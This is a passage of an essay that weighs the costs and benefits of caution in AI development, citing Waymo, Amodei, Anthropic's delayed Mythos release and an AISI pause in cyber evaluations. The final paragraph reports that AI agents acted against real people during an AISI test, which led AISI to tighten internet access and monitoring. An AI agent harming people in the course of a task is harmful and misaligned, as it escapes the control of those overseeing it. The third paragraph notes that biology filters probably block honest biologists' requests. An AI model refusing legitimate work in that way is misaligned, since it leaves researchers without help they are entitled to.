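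But Waymo got that record by being careful. It spent more than a decade on development before it opened a fully driverless service to the public, and it began with safety drivers in marked areas of suburban Phoenix, where the roads were new and the weather was good. This let Waymo learn by trial and error in real traffic while limiting the harm from mistakes. A company that had skipped the early stages might have hurt enough people to end the experiment.

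Amodei gives the most personal account of the harm delay can do. His father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, any long pause would do terrible harm. The six-week delay would do much less. If advanced AI would save a million lives a year, postponing it by the same 2 to 3 days as the dangers would lead to about 5,500 to 8,200 deaths. The delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by roughly one in a million. Critics who think the delay is too short to achieve anything cannot also say that it does great harm, unless it postpones the benefits by much more than the dangers.

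Anthropic's delay in releasing Mythos had benefits as well as drawbacks. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe the model as having the hacking ability of a nation state, and the company set up Project Glasswing to try to prevent a cybersecurity crisis. AI systems have found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software this year, according to Williams, and the owners of that software are better off learning of them before attackers do. The biology filters are harder to judge. They may have stopped someone from making a weapon, but they have probably also blocked requests from some honest biologists. A count of those blocked requests would be the kind of evidence that critics of precaution need.

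Caution can also delay learning about safety. AISI paused its most dangerous cyber evaluations after agents acted against real people during one of its tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI first tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. AISI resumed most of its work at the end of September, about two months after reporting the incident. During the pause, the government had less information about what new models could do, while the models were improving unusually fast.
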